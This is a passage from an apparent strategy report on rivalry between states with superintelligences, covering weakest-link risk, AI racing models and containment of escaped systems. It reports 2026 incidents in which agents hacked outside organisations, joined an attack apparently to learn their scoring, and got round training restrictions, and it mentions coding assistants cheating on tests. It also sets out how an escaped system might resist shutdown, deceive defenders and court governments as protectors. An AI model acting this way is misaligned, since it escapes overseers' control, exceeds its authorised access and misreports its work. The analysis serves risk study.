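The ladder would also lose some of its middle steps if two superintelligences left each other few ways to hack into their systems, as the earlier model of software flaws suggests they might. A state alarmed by its rival could then complain or bomb, but would have few options between the two. A threat to bomb is harder to believe than a threat to hack, and carrying it out is far more likely to start a war.

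States would also need new red lines. If every power already used AI to do its AI research, doing so would no longer signal a bid for dominance. The danger would come from the next breakthrough, such as a way to find every submarine, and the research behind it might run unnoticed on the same computers as weather forecasts.

When there are more than two powers, each may leave the sabotage to another. Suppose one state makes a bid for dominance. Stopping it would benefit each of the others by 50 units, but retaliation would do 20 units of harm to whichever state acted. If two states were each able to stop it and decided independently, there would be a 16 percent chance that neither acted, in the equilibrium where both act with the same probability. With five such states, the chance that none acted would be about 32 percent. Having more states able to respond can therefore make a bid for dominance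 safer for the state attempting it, unless the others agree beforehand who will respond.

Rivals could try to preserve the threat by agreeing to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Inspectors could check that the largest data centres stood above ground and away from cities, but they couldn't prove that a state had no hidden copy of its model. An agreement could therefore keep most of each state's computing power exposed to attack without enabling anyone to eliminate its superintelligence.

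Even with such an agreement, the threat of sabotage would restrain states less than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because losing data centres is not as bad as losing cities. A state that was close to being able to launch a disarming strike might accept that loss. Among powers that had dispersed and hardened their systems, the balance would still depend mainly on whether their nuclear forces could survive such a strike. If one of those systems escaped its owner's control, the same dispersal and hardening would make it very hard for anyone else to shut it down.

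## One state's loss of control as a danger to all

This report assumes that a careful owner can keep control of a superintelligence, but some owners may not be careful. A government might skip a month of tests to catch up with a rival, or run a stolen model without the safeguards its designers relied on. According to Premise 4 of the argument against a lasting balance, a resulting loss of control would endanger every state, and threats would not prevent it.

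### Why threats do little against accidents

Deterrence works by changing a government's decisions, but a government whose superintelligence escapes never decided to release it. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on how armed forces lose control of new technology, makes this point to American planners who expect a technological lead to keep their country safe. The lead may deter attacks, but rivals soon copy the technology, and they are likely to have lower safety standards and spend less on safety.

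Threats can still affect how careful a government is beforehand. Suppose each of five states would lose 1,000 if a superintelligence escaped anywhere, and one of them can save 15 a year by dropping some precautions. Dropping them raises the yearly chance of an escape by one percentage point, which adds an expected loss of 10 a year for that state and 50 for all five together. The state drops them anyway because it saves more than it expects to lose.

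The other four could threaten to punish the state if its system escaped, but the punishment would have to exceed 500 to change its decision. The government might also doubt that anyone could punish it after an escape. If the others instead penalized the state for dropping the precautions, whether or not anything went wrong, the penalty would need to be only a little over 5 a year.

The economist Hal Varian reached a similar conclusion about computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which considers systems that are only as reliable as their least careful operator. Making operators pay for every failure in such systems does not generally produce enough effort, but penalising only those who fall below a set standard of care can. Applying such a rule to states would require agreeing on the standard and checking whether each state met it, which is harder than noticing a missile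 attack.

### The least careful state

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in general terms. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what everyone contributed. Under his *weakest-link* rule, it equals the smallest contribution:

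*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

His example was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, however high the others are.

The risk from several superintelligences is similar, except that every owner adds to it. Suppose five states each have one. Four of them have a 0.1 percent chance a year of losing control, and the fifth has a 2 percent chance. If the risks stay constant and the failures are independent, the chance that none of them loses control within a century is

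0.999^400 × 0.98^100,

or about 9 percent. Without the careless state, it would be about 67 percent.

| Yearly risk of losing control | Chance of no loss of control in a century |
|---|---|
| Four states at 0.1%, one at 2% | 9% |
| Four at zero, one at 2% | 13% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 1% | 25% |
| All five at 0.1% | 61% |
| Only the four careful states, at 0.1% | 67% |

If the four careful states eliminated their own risk, the chance of a safe century would rise only from 9 to 13 percent. They would raise it more by helping the careless state halve its risk.

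It is a strong assumption that the five states would fail independently. If they all copied the same design, one hidden flaw might make them all lose control at once. If each had a 0.1 percent yearly risk and they always failed together, the chance of a century without a failure would be 90 percent, compared with 61 percent if they failed independently. Shared methods can therefore make the first failure less likely, but they would also leave nobody with a working system to respond to it. The risk in one year may also depend on earlier years, since a near miss could make every government more careful.

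A careless state can also make others less careful. In Varian's model, an operator that sees a partner making little effort reduces its own to match, because the extra effort would be wasted. States with superintelligences would have less reason to do this, since each state's precautions would still reduce the total risk. But a government that expected a rival to cause a catastrophe within a few decades would gain less from precautions whose benefits were spread over a century.

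The more states that have a superintelligence, the more likely it is that at least one of them is very careless. If each state has an independent 10 percent chance of being very careless, the chance that at least one is rises from 19 percent with two states to 41 percent with five. In Varian's model, reliability falls as the number of operators grows if their costs differ, but not if the operators are identical.

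Careful owners may be able to protect themselves separately. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that a cautious islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If each of them owns half of a square island, he needs a dyke three times as long as one side of the island, instead of twice as long, but he stays dry whatever his neighbour does.

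A state could try something similar by cutting its networks off from the rest of the world and making its own chips and medicines. This might protect it from a system that spread only through computers, but would protect it much less if the system released a pathogen or provoked a nuclear war. Isolation might also make the state too poor to compete with rivals that kept trading.

### How racing makes states careless

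*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead even rational teams to take enormous risks. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

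A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 50 percent, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety level to 49 percent, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, because the winner's AI avoids disaster half the time, so the better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster,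 which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

With five teams, each expects to win only one race in five. Starting from the same 50 percent, a cut of one point would still gain a team 0.005 but would cost it only 0.002, because its own safety matters only if it wins. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 20 percent and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The general formula for this case is

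*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the result is 1 or more.

Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60 percent. The race is also safer when winning depends more on skill than on skipping precautions. If *µ* is 2, two completely hostile teams take full precautions, because skipping them would raise a team's chance of winning too little to be worth the risk.

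More information makes the race more dangerous. The following table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by cutting precautions. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions too to stay ahead. This complicates Kreps's argument that openness would make an AI race safer. Openness could reduce the fear of surprise attack and still encourage teams to rush, unless it also helped the rivals agree to slow down.

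These percentages depend on payoffs chosen for illustration. The model also stops when one team succeeds, but with several superintelligences, each new breakthrough could start another race. A state that had been careful in the first race would have to resist the same temptation in each one.

Some governments may accept even greater risks than the model allows. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the model, someone who preferred a disaster to a rival's victory would have an *e* above 1.

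The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real governments would disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic one could decide for everybody. Rendall and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If five states each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will switch it on.

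### Corner-cutting, incidents and pauses

Miles Brundage saw companies trading safety for speed in this way in 2025. In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held a finished model for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

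Better testing methods could explain part of the change. Brundage replies that companies should then have been fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and several companies sold coding assistants that sometimes cheated on programming problems.

Security was also poor. Brundage cites RAND research that found the leading companies were years away from being able to stop skilled state hackers. Theft can move a system from a careful owner to a careless one, and the thief may not get the staff, tests and monitoring that kept it under control.

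In 2026 several developers discovered that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic models had broken into the computers of three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated an attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that more than half of the OpenAI agents being tested had joined it, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored.

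Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies accepted these delays while competing with each other, so competition had not eliminated caution.

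But the companies stopped only after the incidents, and only briefly. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September another of its agents got round the restrictions on a training run, according to the Press Trust of India, and the company announced a much broader pause. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

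Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts similar behavior when everyone's capability is public. In that version of the model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

The pauses are only weak evidence of how states would behave. The companies had published what happened and had to answer to customers, journalists and regulators. A military laboratory could hide both the accident and its decision to carry on, and its government could not easily tell whether a foreign laboratory had paused too. The incidents also involved systems that their owners could still switch off. They show that a near miss can make a developer more careful, which could reduce the risk over time, but an owner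 might lose control of a superintelligence without having a near miss first.

### Whether other superintelligences could contain an escaped one

Loss of control would be less dangerous if the remaining states could use their own superintelligences to find and stop the escaped system. They would start with huge advantages in computing power, factories and armed forces. If the escaped system had one ten-thousandth of their computing power, and that fraction doubled every week, it would need about 13 weeks to match them. If the defenders took a week to trace it, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, they would still be far ahead.

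In the five-state example, even imperfect containment would make a large difference.

| Chance of containing each escape | Chance of a century with no uncontained escape |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 98% |

The early escapes might also be easy to stop. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a system might rebel before it had a good chance of success. The system might expect its owner to delete or replace it soon, and prefer a small chance of escape to none. It might want something short of world domination, or it might overestimate its own abilities. A few failed attempts would warn governments and help them practise their response. But a more capable system might wait, so governments could not judge from these attempts how dangerous the most patient systems were.

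Rendall and colleagues list Steven Byrnes, who wrote *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), among the analysts who warn that AI could favour attackers over defenders. A defender has to protect power stations, water supplies and hospitals everywhere, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If an escaped system made 50 independent attempts to cause a catastrophe, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 percent.

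The escaped system may also be willing to use weapons that states avoid. A government that releases a pathogen endangers its own people, but a computer system can't catch a disease. The system might still need people to run power plants and make chips, which would give it a reason to spare them until robots could do the work.

Defenders would also have to reach the computers running the system. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI may be unable to stop an AI that does not obey the law, because the people who control the defensive AI have to obey it. A government could change its own laws in an emergency, but not those of other countries. If an escaped system had copies on servers in 40 countries, the government would have to ask each country's government for access or break in without permission. If one of them was a nuclear-armed rival, breaking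 in might look like the start of a war.

If one state lost control of its superintelligence, containing it would depend on trust that the rivals might not have. The state would need to admit the loss quickly and describe the system in detail, although this could expose military secrets and invite blame. The others would have to believe that it was telling the truth and not using a supposed accident to explain away an attack. A channel for reporting such incidents might help if the governments had already agreed on what to disclose and whose computers each could enter.

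The defending superintelligences might also share the escaped one's faults. If all the states had trained their systems in similar ways, the escaped system might be able to deceive the others or persuade them to help it. Systems built independently would give better protection than copies of one design, though rival governments would find it harder to check each other's work. The defenders' aims might also drift during the contest.

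States might instead try to bargain with the escaped system or threaten it. If it wanted to survive, it might accept a limited supply of computing power in return for leaving people alone. But Rendall and colleagues note that people would fear the system was growing stronger, and the system would expect people to try to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

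### An escaped system that offers its services

Rivalry between states also gives an escaped system a way to find protectors. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 essay by Lukas Gloor, who imagined a superintelligence sending foreign governments its source code and instructions for building it, and promising to help them dominate the world. The system would do best to approach governments with little to lose and much to gain.

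A government that was already losing might accept a superintelligence's offer to help it win, even if it distrusted the system. Suppose the government values its present prospects at 10, victory with the system's help at 100, and betrayal at zero. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the system will keep its promise, accepting has an expected value of 20, so it accepts. A government that values its present prospects at 60 would refuse. The same offer would therefore tempt a weak state more than a strong one, and a state that had just fallen behind might be the most willing to accept.

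The system may need only one government to agree. If it approached four governments and each had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one did would be 34 percent. With ten governments, it would be 65 percent. This resembles the weakest-link problem, except that the weakest link here is the most desperate state, which may have been careful with its own AI.

Once a nuclear power was sheltering the escaped system, other states could not raid the data centres running it without risking nuclear retaliation. They might also have to treat any new weapons the system built as the host's own, so an accidental escape would become part of the rivalry between states. The host might believe it controlled the system until the system no longer needed the host.

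A state with its own controlled superintelligence would have less reason to accept the offer, because it would need the help less and could use its own system to examine the offer. The greatest danger may come from nuclear-armed states without a superintelligence. The leading powers could reduce the temptation by promising to protect any government that reported such an offer and to share some of the benefits of their own systems with it. Their promises would have to be more believable than those of a system that might be much better at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that even current AI beat champion debaters at persuasion.

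### Rivals' reasons to help each other with safety

If one state's accident could destroy all of them, rivals have a selfish reason to make each other more careful. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule made cooperation easier, because people who hold back cannot rely on others to make up the difference. He used this to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty, people who shirk endanger themselves as well as others.

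A small game that Brooks reproduces from a textbook shows the incentive. Two people can each pay 1 towards a shared defence that is worth 2 to each of them, but only if both pay. Each gains 1 if both pay and loses 1 by paying alone, so paying is worthwhile whenever the other person is more likely than not to pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same tendency in experiments. People behaved much as the theory predicts, with free riding least common when the smallest contribution determines the outcome and most common when only the largest does.

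But the game leaves out the lead a state can gain by skipping precautions. Suppose a state's rival takes precautions, and the state would gain 3 by skipping its own but only 1 by taking them. It then does better by skipping them, and cooperation breaks down. Hirshleifer's reasoning therefore applies best to precautions that don't slow a state down much, such as better locks on data centres, and less well to a six-month delay before using a new system.

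Research into controlling superintelligence is different, because one good solution could serve every state. Hirshleifer called this the *best-shot* case, and found that people are even less willing to contribute in it than to an ordinary public good. A state that races would still want a solution for its own system, so someone would probably fund the research. The state that found a solution might not share it, but if it did, Rendall and colleagues think other states would probably adopt it.

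The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about *permissive action links*, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile. Brundage applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI, and that each would usually prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be well guarded. Secure chips might be so hard to design that researchers would have to test the designs openly, in which case the two countries could have good security only by working together.

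The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a method that makes a superintelligence follow instructions also makes it more useful for designing weapons, whereas a permissive action link did not make Soviet missiles more accurate. A state may therefore hesitate to give a rival its best control methods. It would lose less by sharing tests that detect dangerous behaviour, or warnings about designs that had failed.

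Making systems safer could also encourage racing. Suppose a state would gain 5 by racing and lose 100 if its system escaped. If it sees a 10 percent chance of escape, it holds back, because the expected loss is 10. If a rival's help reduces that chance to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 1 and the state races. The risk to everyone has then risen from zero to 1 percent, even though the help made the system ten times safer. This suggests that rivals should combine technical help with an agreement about how fast to proceed. It is not a reason to keep safety research secret from a state that is going to race anyway.

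### One superintelligence or several

Defenders of a multipolar world can reply that a singleton could lose control too, and would have no rival to rescue it. If a world government ran a single superintelligence with a 2 percent yearly risk of escape, it would have only a 13 percent chance of going a century without an escape, not much better than the five states in the earlier example. Its system might also be harder to stop, because it would already control the armed forces and the factories.

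Whether several states or a singleton would be safer depends heavily on whether an escaped system can be contained. If five states each have a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an escape, they have a 61 percent chance of avoiding one for a century. If nobody can contain an escaped system, a singleton would be equally safe with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, five times that of each state. If the states could contain nine in ten escapes, their chance of avoiding an uncontained one for a century would be 95 percent, and the singleton would have to keep its yearly risk to about 0.05 percent to match them.

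A singleton would not have to neglect safety to stay ahead of rivals, so it might achieve such a low risk. It could also divide its work among several separately designed systems and have them monitor one another. But a government with no rivals might become complacent, and an official who noticed a problem would have no other government to warn if superiors ignored it.

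## Whether a balance could last, and what could replace it

If the yearly risk of failure stays constant, a balance is almost certain to fail eventually, because small yearly risks add up (premise 5). If the risk falls, the balance's chance of lasting depends on how fast it falls. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent a year and falls steadily, halving every ten years. The balance then has about an 86 percent chance of never failing. If the risk takes fifty years to halve, the chance is about 48 percent.

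Some risks fall and still end every balance. Suppose the risk in year *t* is 1/(99 + *t*). It starts at 1 percent, drops to half of that after a century and to a tenth after nine centuries. The chance that the balance survives *T* years is then

99 / (99 + *T*),

which is about 50 percent after a century and 9 percent after a thousand years, and keeps falling towards zero.

The risk also has to keep falling. If a risk that halves every ten years stops falling once it reaches 0.1 percent a year, the balance has about a one in three chance of lasting a thousand years. Rendall and colleagues call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, and they are right if the risk never drops below some fixed level. But failure could take a very long time, since a balance with a constant risk of 0.001 percent a year would have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten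 thousand years.

### Estimates of the risk of nuclear war

Nobody can measure the risk to a balance between superintelligences, but several groups have estimated the risk of nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The table shows these answers, and those from some earlier surveys the paper collected, as yearly risks, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the years each forecast covered.

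| Survey | Event | Who answered | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts | 0.68% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack | 79 security experts | 2.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 12 experts | 0.11% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 88 superforecasters | 0.05% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 110 experts | 0.25% |
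| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 41 superforecasters | 0.05% |

The highest figure is more than forty times the lowest, partly because the events differ. A single bomb would count as a nuclear attack, while killing a tenth of humanity would probably take an all-out war. But the 2024 experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their answers still differed widely. At a yearly risk of 0.25 percent, a balance has an even chance of lasting about 280 years, and at 0.05 percent, about 1,400. The physicist David Gross has suggested 2 percent a year, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, though he called this a crude estimate. At that rate, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within 35 years.

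All these figures have a weak basis. Forecasters normally improve by checking many predictions against what happened, but states have used nuclear weapons in only one war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts estimated how far imaginary crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, would escalate. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimate implied an all-out war after about eleven seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

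That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because people who give extremely small numbers probably mean that something won't happen. But estimates still typically differed by many orders of magnitude, and the answers from nuclear experts, country specialists and professional forecasters did not differ consistently from one another. The workshops also estimated the risk per crisis, and converting that into a yearly risk requires predicting how often such crises will occur.

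Uncertainty about the yearly risk of war makes a long peace more likely than the average estimate suggests. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, and a constant risk of that size would leave less than a 1 percent chance of a thousand years without war. But the actual chance is about 45 percent, because the peace will probably last if the lower figure is right.

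It is also unclear how well these estimates apply to superintelligence. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk would change if missile submarines became easier to detect, and the median respondent's forecast did not change. The respondents may have agreed with Fearon that states would still be able to retaliate, or they may have imagined somewhat better sonar rather than a system that could find every submarine at once.

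### What could make the risk fall

The median expert in the same survey thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts most favoured a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each state would look for ways its own weapons could go off by accident or mistake. They gave each only about a 15 percent chance of adoption.

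Halving the risk once would be well worth doing, but it would not answer premise 5. It would turn an even chance of lasting 280 years into an even chance of lasting 550. To keep the total risk small, governments would have to keep finding improvements of the same size, and they do not seem to be finding any now. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), old and new negative trends solidified in 2025, a year of military operations in three regions where nuclear weapons could have been used.

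With superintelligence, the danger may come mainly from new inventions. If each major military breakthrough has a 5 percent chance of ending the balance, the balance has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten of them, whether they take a decade or a century. Fast progress would then make the early years very dangerous, but important military discoveries would also run out sooner. The total risk would be limited if only a few such breakthroughs were possible, but nobody knows how many are.

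In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a way to estimate the danger of each one. They have independent AI systems in mind, but their model also fits states that use superintelligences to design weapons. The leader needs a time *A* to prepare an attack. Its rival is behind by a time *L* and then needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

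*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one of their examples, if the figures are read as days, the attack takes about 30 days, the rival is about 15 days behind, and the defence takes about three days. Allowing for some uncertainty in each time, the leader has roughly a 0.3 percent chance of winning. In another, the attack takes six days and the rival is 60 days behind, so the leader is almost certain to win. Two states that were close together might therefore survive most breakthroughs. But if each breakthrough carried a 0.3 percent risk, the combined risk over a hundred of them would be about 26 percent.

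If rival states spread far enough apart in space, the risk of one conquering the others might eventually fall, even if they never trusted each other. Millidge thinks that defenders would have the advantage in a war between distant parts of space, so a power that had settled in one region would be very hard to dislodge. But the start of this expansion could be dangerous, because a state that stopped its rivals from launching spacecraft could claim nearly all the resources beyond the Earth. Millidge counts this as a second opportunity, after the creation of AGI, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that the state would have to maintain the ban for thousands and perhaps millions of years.

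### Promises that a state cannot take back

States that already have superintelligences might also use them to make agreements that today's governments cannot. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could monitor arms control treaties and help countries bind themselves. For instance, two states might promise not to develop a way of finding each other's submarines. Each could let the other's AI inspect its laboratories, running on a sealed computer that could send out only one of two messages, "compliant" or "not compliant". The inspecting state would learn whether its rival was cheating without learning any other secrets.

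The inspectors would have to find a hidden project before it succeeded. If they had a 50 percent chance of finding it in any year and the project took four years, about 6 percent of such projects would escape detection. If superintelligence cut the work to one year, half would escape. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent as research gets faster. The inspected state might also use its superintelligence to deceive the inspectors.

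A state would also struggle to make a binding promise if its superintelligence obeyed it, because it could order the system to respect a treaty today and to violate it next year. To bind itself, the state would have to give up some control by building a system that refused certain orders and that it could not replace or retrain. Its rival would also need to know that the state had no second, fully obedient system hidden elsewhere.

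If all this worked, the world would still be multipolar. Each state would keep its own forces and could refuse any further agreement. It would also own the system that enforced its promises, and no authority would stand above all the states.

### A joint system that keeps the peace

The states could instead build one superintelligence together and give it a narrow job, such as preventing invasions and stopping anyone from building certain weapons. To do this reliably, it would have to be stronger than the forces of any state that later backed out of the agreement. The states would therefore have to trust it with their survival, and each would have to be sure that none of the others had hidden a way to take control of it.

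The months before the members switched the system on could be tense. A state that expected to dominate the others in a few years would lose that opportunity, and a state that distrusted the design might see its last chance to act. The nuclear powers that had not joined would have to decide whether to accept the system's authority. If one refused, the members could leave it alone and accept that the system would not keep the peace everywhere, or try to disarm it and risk the war they had built the system to prevent.

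The members would also need a rule for switching the system off. If any member could do so alone, each could free itself to start a war. If all of them had to agree, one member that benefited from a mistake could prevent the others from correcting it. Suppose each of five members has an independent 80 percent chance of voting to stop a system that is making a serious mistake. If all five votes were required, the system would be stopped only 33 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent if four were enough. But the four-vote rule would also let any four members remove the fifth's protection.

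Whether the result would be a singleton depends on what the system is set up to do. Nobody could threaten its supremacy, but a system that only prevented invasions would leave taxes, laws and schools to the states, so it would not fully meet Bostrom's definition. Enforcing a ban on dangerous research would take much more power, since the system would have to monitor every laboratory and large data centre in the world. States that gave a system that much power would have formed a singleton by consent, even if each kept its own flag and parliament.

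### Merging the states' systems

A merger could happen more gradually. Millidge notes that AI systems can directly share parts of their minds, such as learned weights, and compares this to bacteria exchanging genes. Two states might first combine the parts of their systems that study diseases, then the parts that watch for missile launches, and keep weapons design separate until they trusted each other more.

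The states would eventually have to decide whose interests the combined system should serve, and how much weight each should get. Millidge thinks that rival AIs might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. States could make a similar bargain. If a state has a 40 percent chance of winning everything in a war, its rival could offer it a guaranteed 40 percent instead. The offer is much better than the war if the resources are so vast that 40 percent of them is almost as good as all of them. It is less attractive to a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival.

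If two states agreed to merge their superintelligences, dividing resources by relative power would encourage them to race until the merger, since each could enlarge its share by growing stronger. Equal shares, or shares based on population, would avoid this, but the stronger state might refuse them. The merged system could also secretly favour one state, and the other might discover this only after dismantling its own system, when it could no longer withdraw. And because both states would rely on the same system, a single hidden flaw could affect them both.

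Partly merged states would still form a multipolar world as long as each could withdraw and defend itself. As they moved more functions into the common system, leaving would become harder and threats to leave less believable. The world might therefore become a singleton without anyone voting to create one or noticing when it happened.

### The dispute over world government

Predictions that rivalry between states must end soon have a poor record. At the start of the 1950s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century either human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would bring back barbarism, or one government would hold all the major weapons of war. He expected an atomic war once Russia had enough bombs.

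None of this had happened by 2000. The United States had become by far the strongest country, but it was not a singleton, because Russia, and to a lesser extent China, could still have destroyed American cities in retaliation. Some people say Russell was half right because the United States had become so strong.

The lesson for superintelligence depends on why his forecast failed. One explanation is that military technology changed less than he expected. Hydrogen bombs, first tested in 1952, were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and no country could reliably shoot down a large missile attack. If the peace depended on this slower change, superintelligence could threaten it by bringing back the rapid change he feared. Another explanation is that politicians who had spoken of winning a nuclear war came to accept that nobody could, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile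 defences. In that case governments might learn to live with superintelligence too, given decades to do it. The failed forecast is also weak evidence about the true odds in 1950, because an event with an even chance of happening fails to happen half the time.

Over long periods, states have mostly merged. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. The Holy Roman Empire contained roughly 300 states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. About seven countries cover the same territory today, and nearly all of them belong to the European Union, NATO or both. But people who expect several powers to persist can point out that independent states have become more common since 1945. The United Nations had 51 members then and now has 193.

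This history is better evidence that many small states become a few large ones than that a few large ones become a single state. Many of the mergers were conquests, and nuclear weapons have made conquest far more dangerous. Voluntary unions have often formed against a common enemy, as the thirteen American colonies did against Britain. A world government would have no foreign enemy to unite its members, although a superintelligence that had escaped from one of them might unite them instead.

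Millidge gives a general reason why the last merger might not happen. He compares the growth of rival AIs to multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. Bigger empires grow faster in these games, but a small early lead often doesn't decide a game between human players, because the others notice who is winning and combine to stop them. After switching sides many times, the players usually settle into two alliances of almost equal strength. He thinks a similar arrangement among AIs could last indefinitely, unless growth was extremely fast or the leader gained a decisive advantage first. The same mechanism protects the weakest state in the three-state model.

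*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts the opposite, that the leader's advantage will grow until it is decisive if the best AI also makes the fastest improvements and states do not coordinate. Both predictions depend on whether the other states ally against the leader before it holds more than half of the world's power. Millidge concedes that players in a game communicate instantly and care only about winning, which makes coalitions easier to form than they were in history. His two evenly matched alliances also spend the rest of the game at war. This result is reassuring about whether both alliances would survive, but much less reassuring if a single war could kill most people.

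### War, tyranny and mistakes nobody can undo

A singleton would remove war between states, though it could still have a civil war. But an attempt to create one by conquest could cause the kind of war that a singleton would prevent. Suppose that forming a singleton carries a one-time 30 percent risk of disaster and no risk afterwards, while a balance carries a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year. The balance then has a lower total risk for the first 71 years and a higher one after that. If its annual risk instead falls steadily, halving every ten years, its total risk never exceeds about 7 percent, and the balance stays safer indefinitely.

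Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a multipolar world could help protect people from tyranny. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. With a single superintelligence, people would have only that one chance, but among a large number, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form alliances to protect it. They tentatively conclude that several superintelligences are safer than one, unless the systems fight constantly and people die in the crossfire.

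When states control their superintelligences, similar reasoning applies to governments. Suppose any government has a 30 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. With a singleton, there is a 30 percent chance that everyone lives under one. With five states whose risks are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one is a tyranny but only about a 0.2 percent chance that all of them are. The average share of governments that are tyrannies is the same in both cases, but with five states there will almost certainly be a free country that can take in refugees and show that another way of living is possible.

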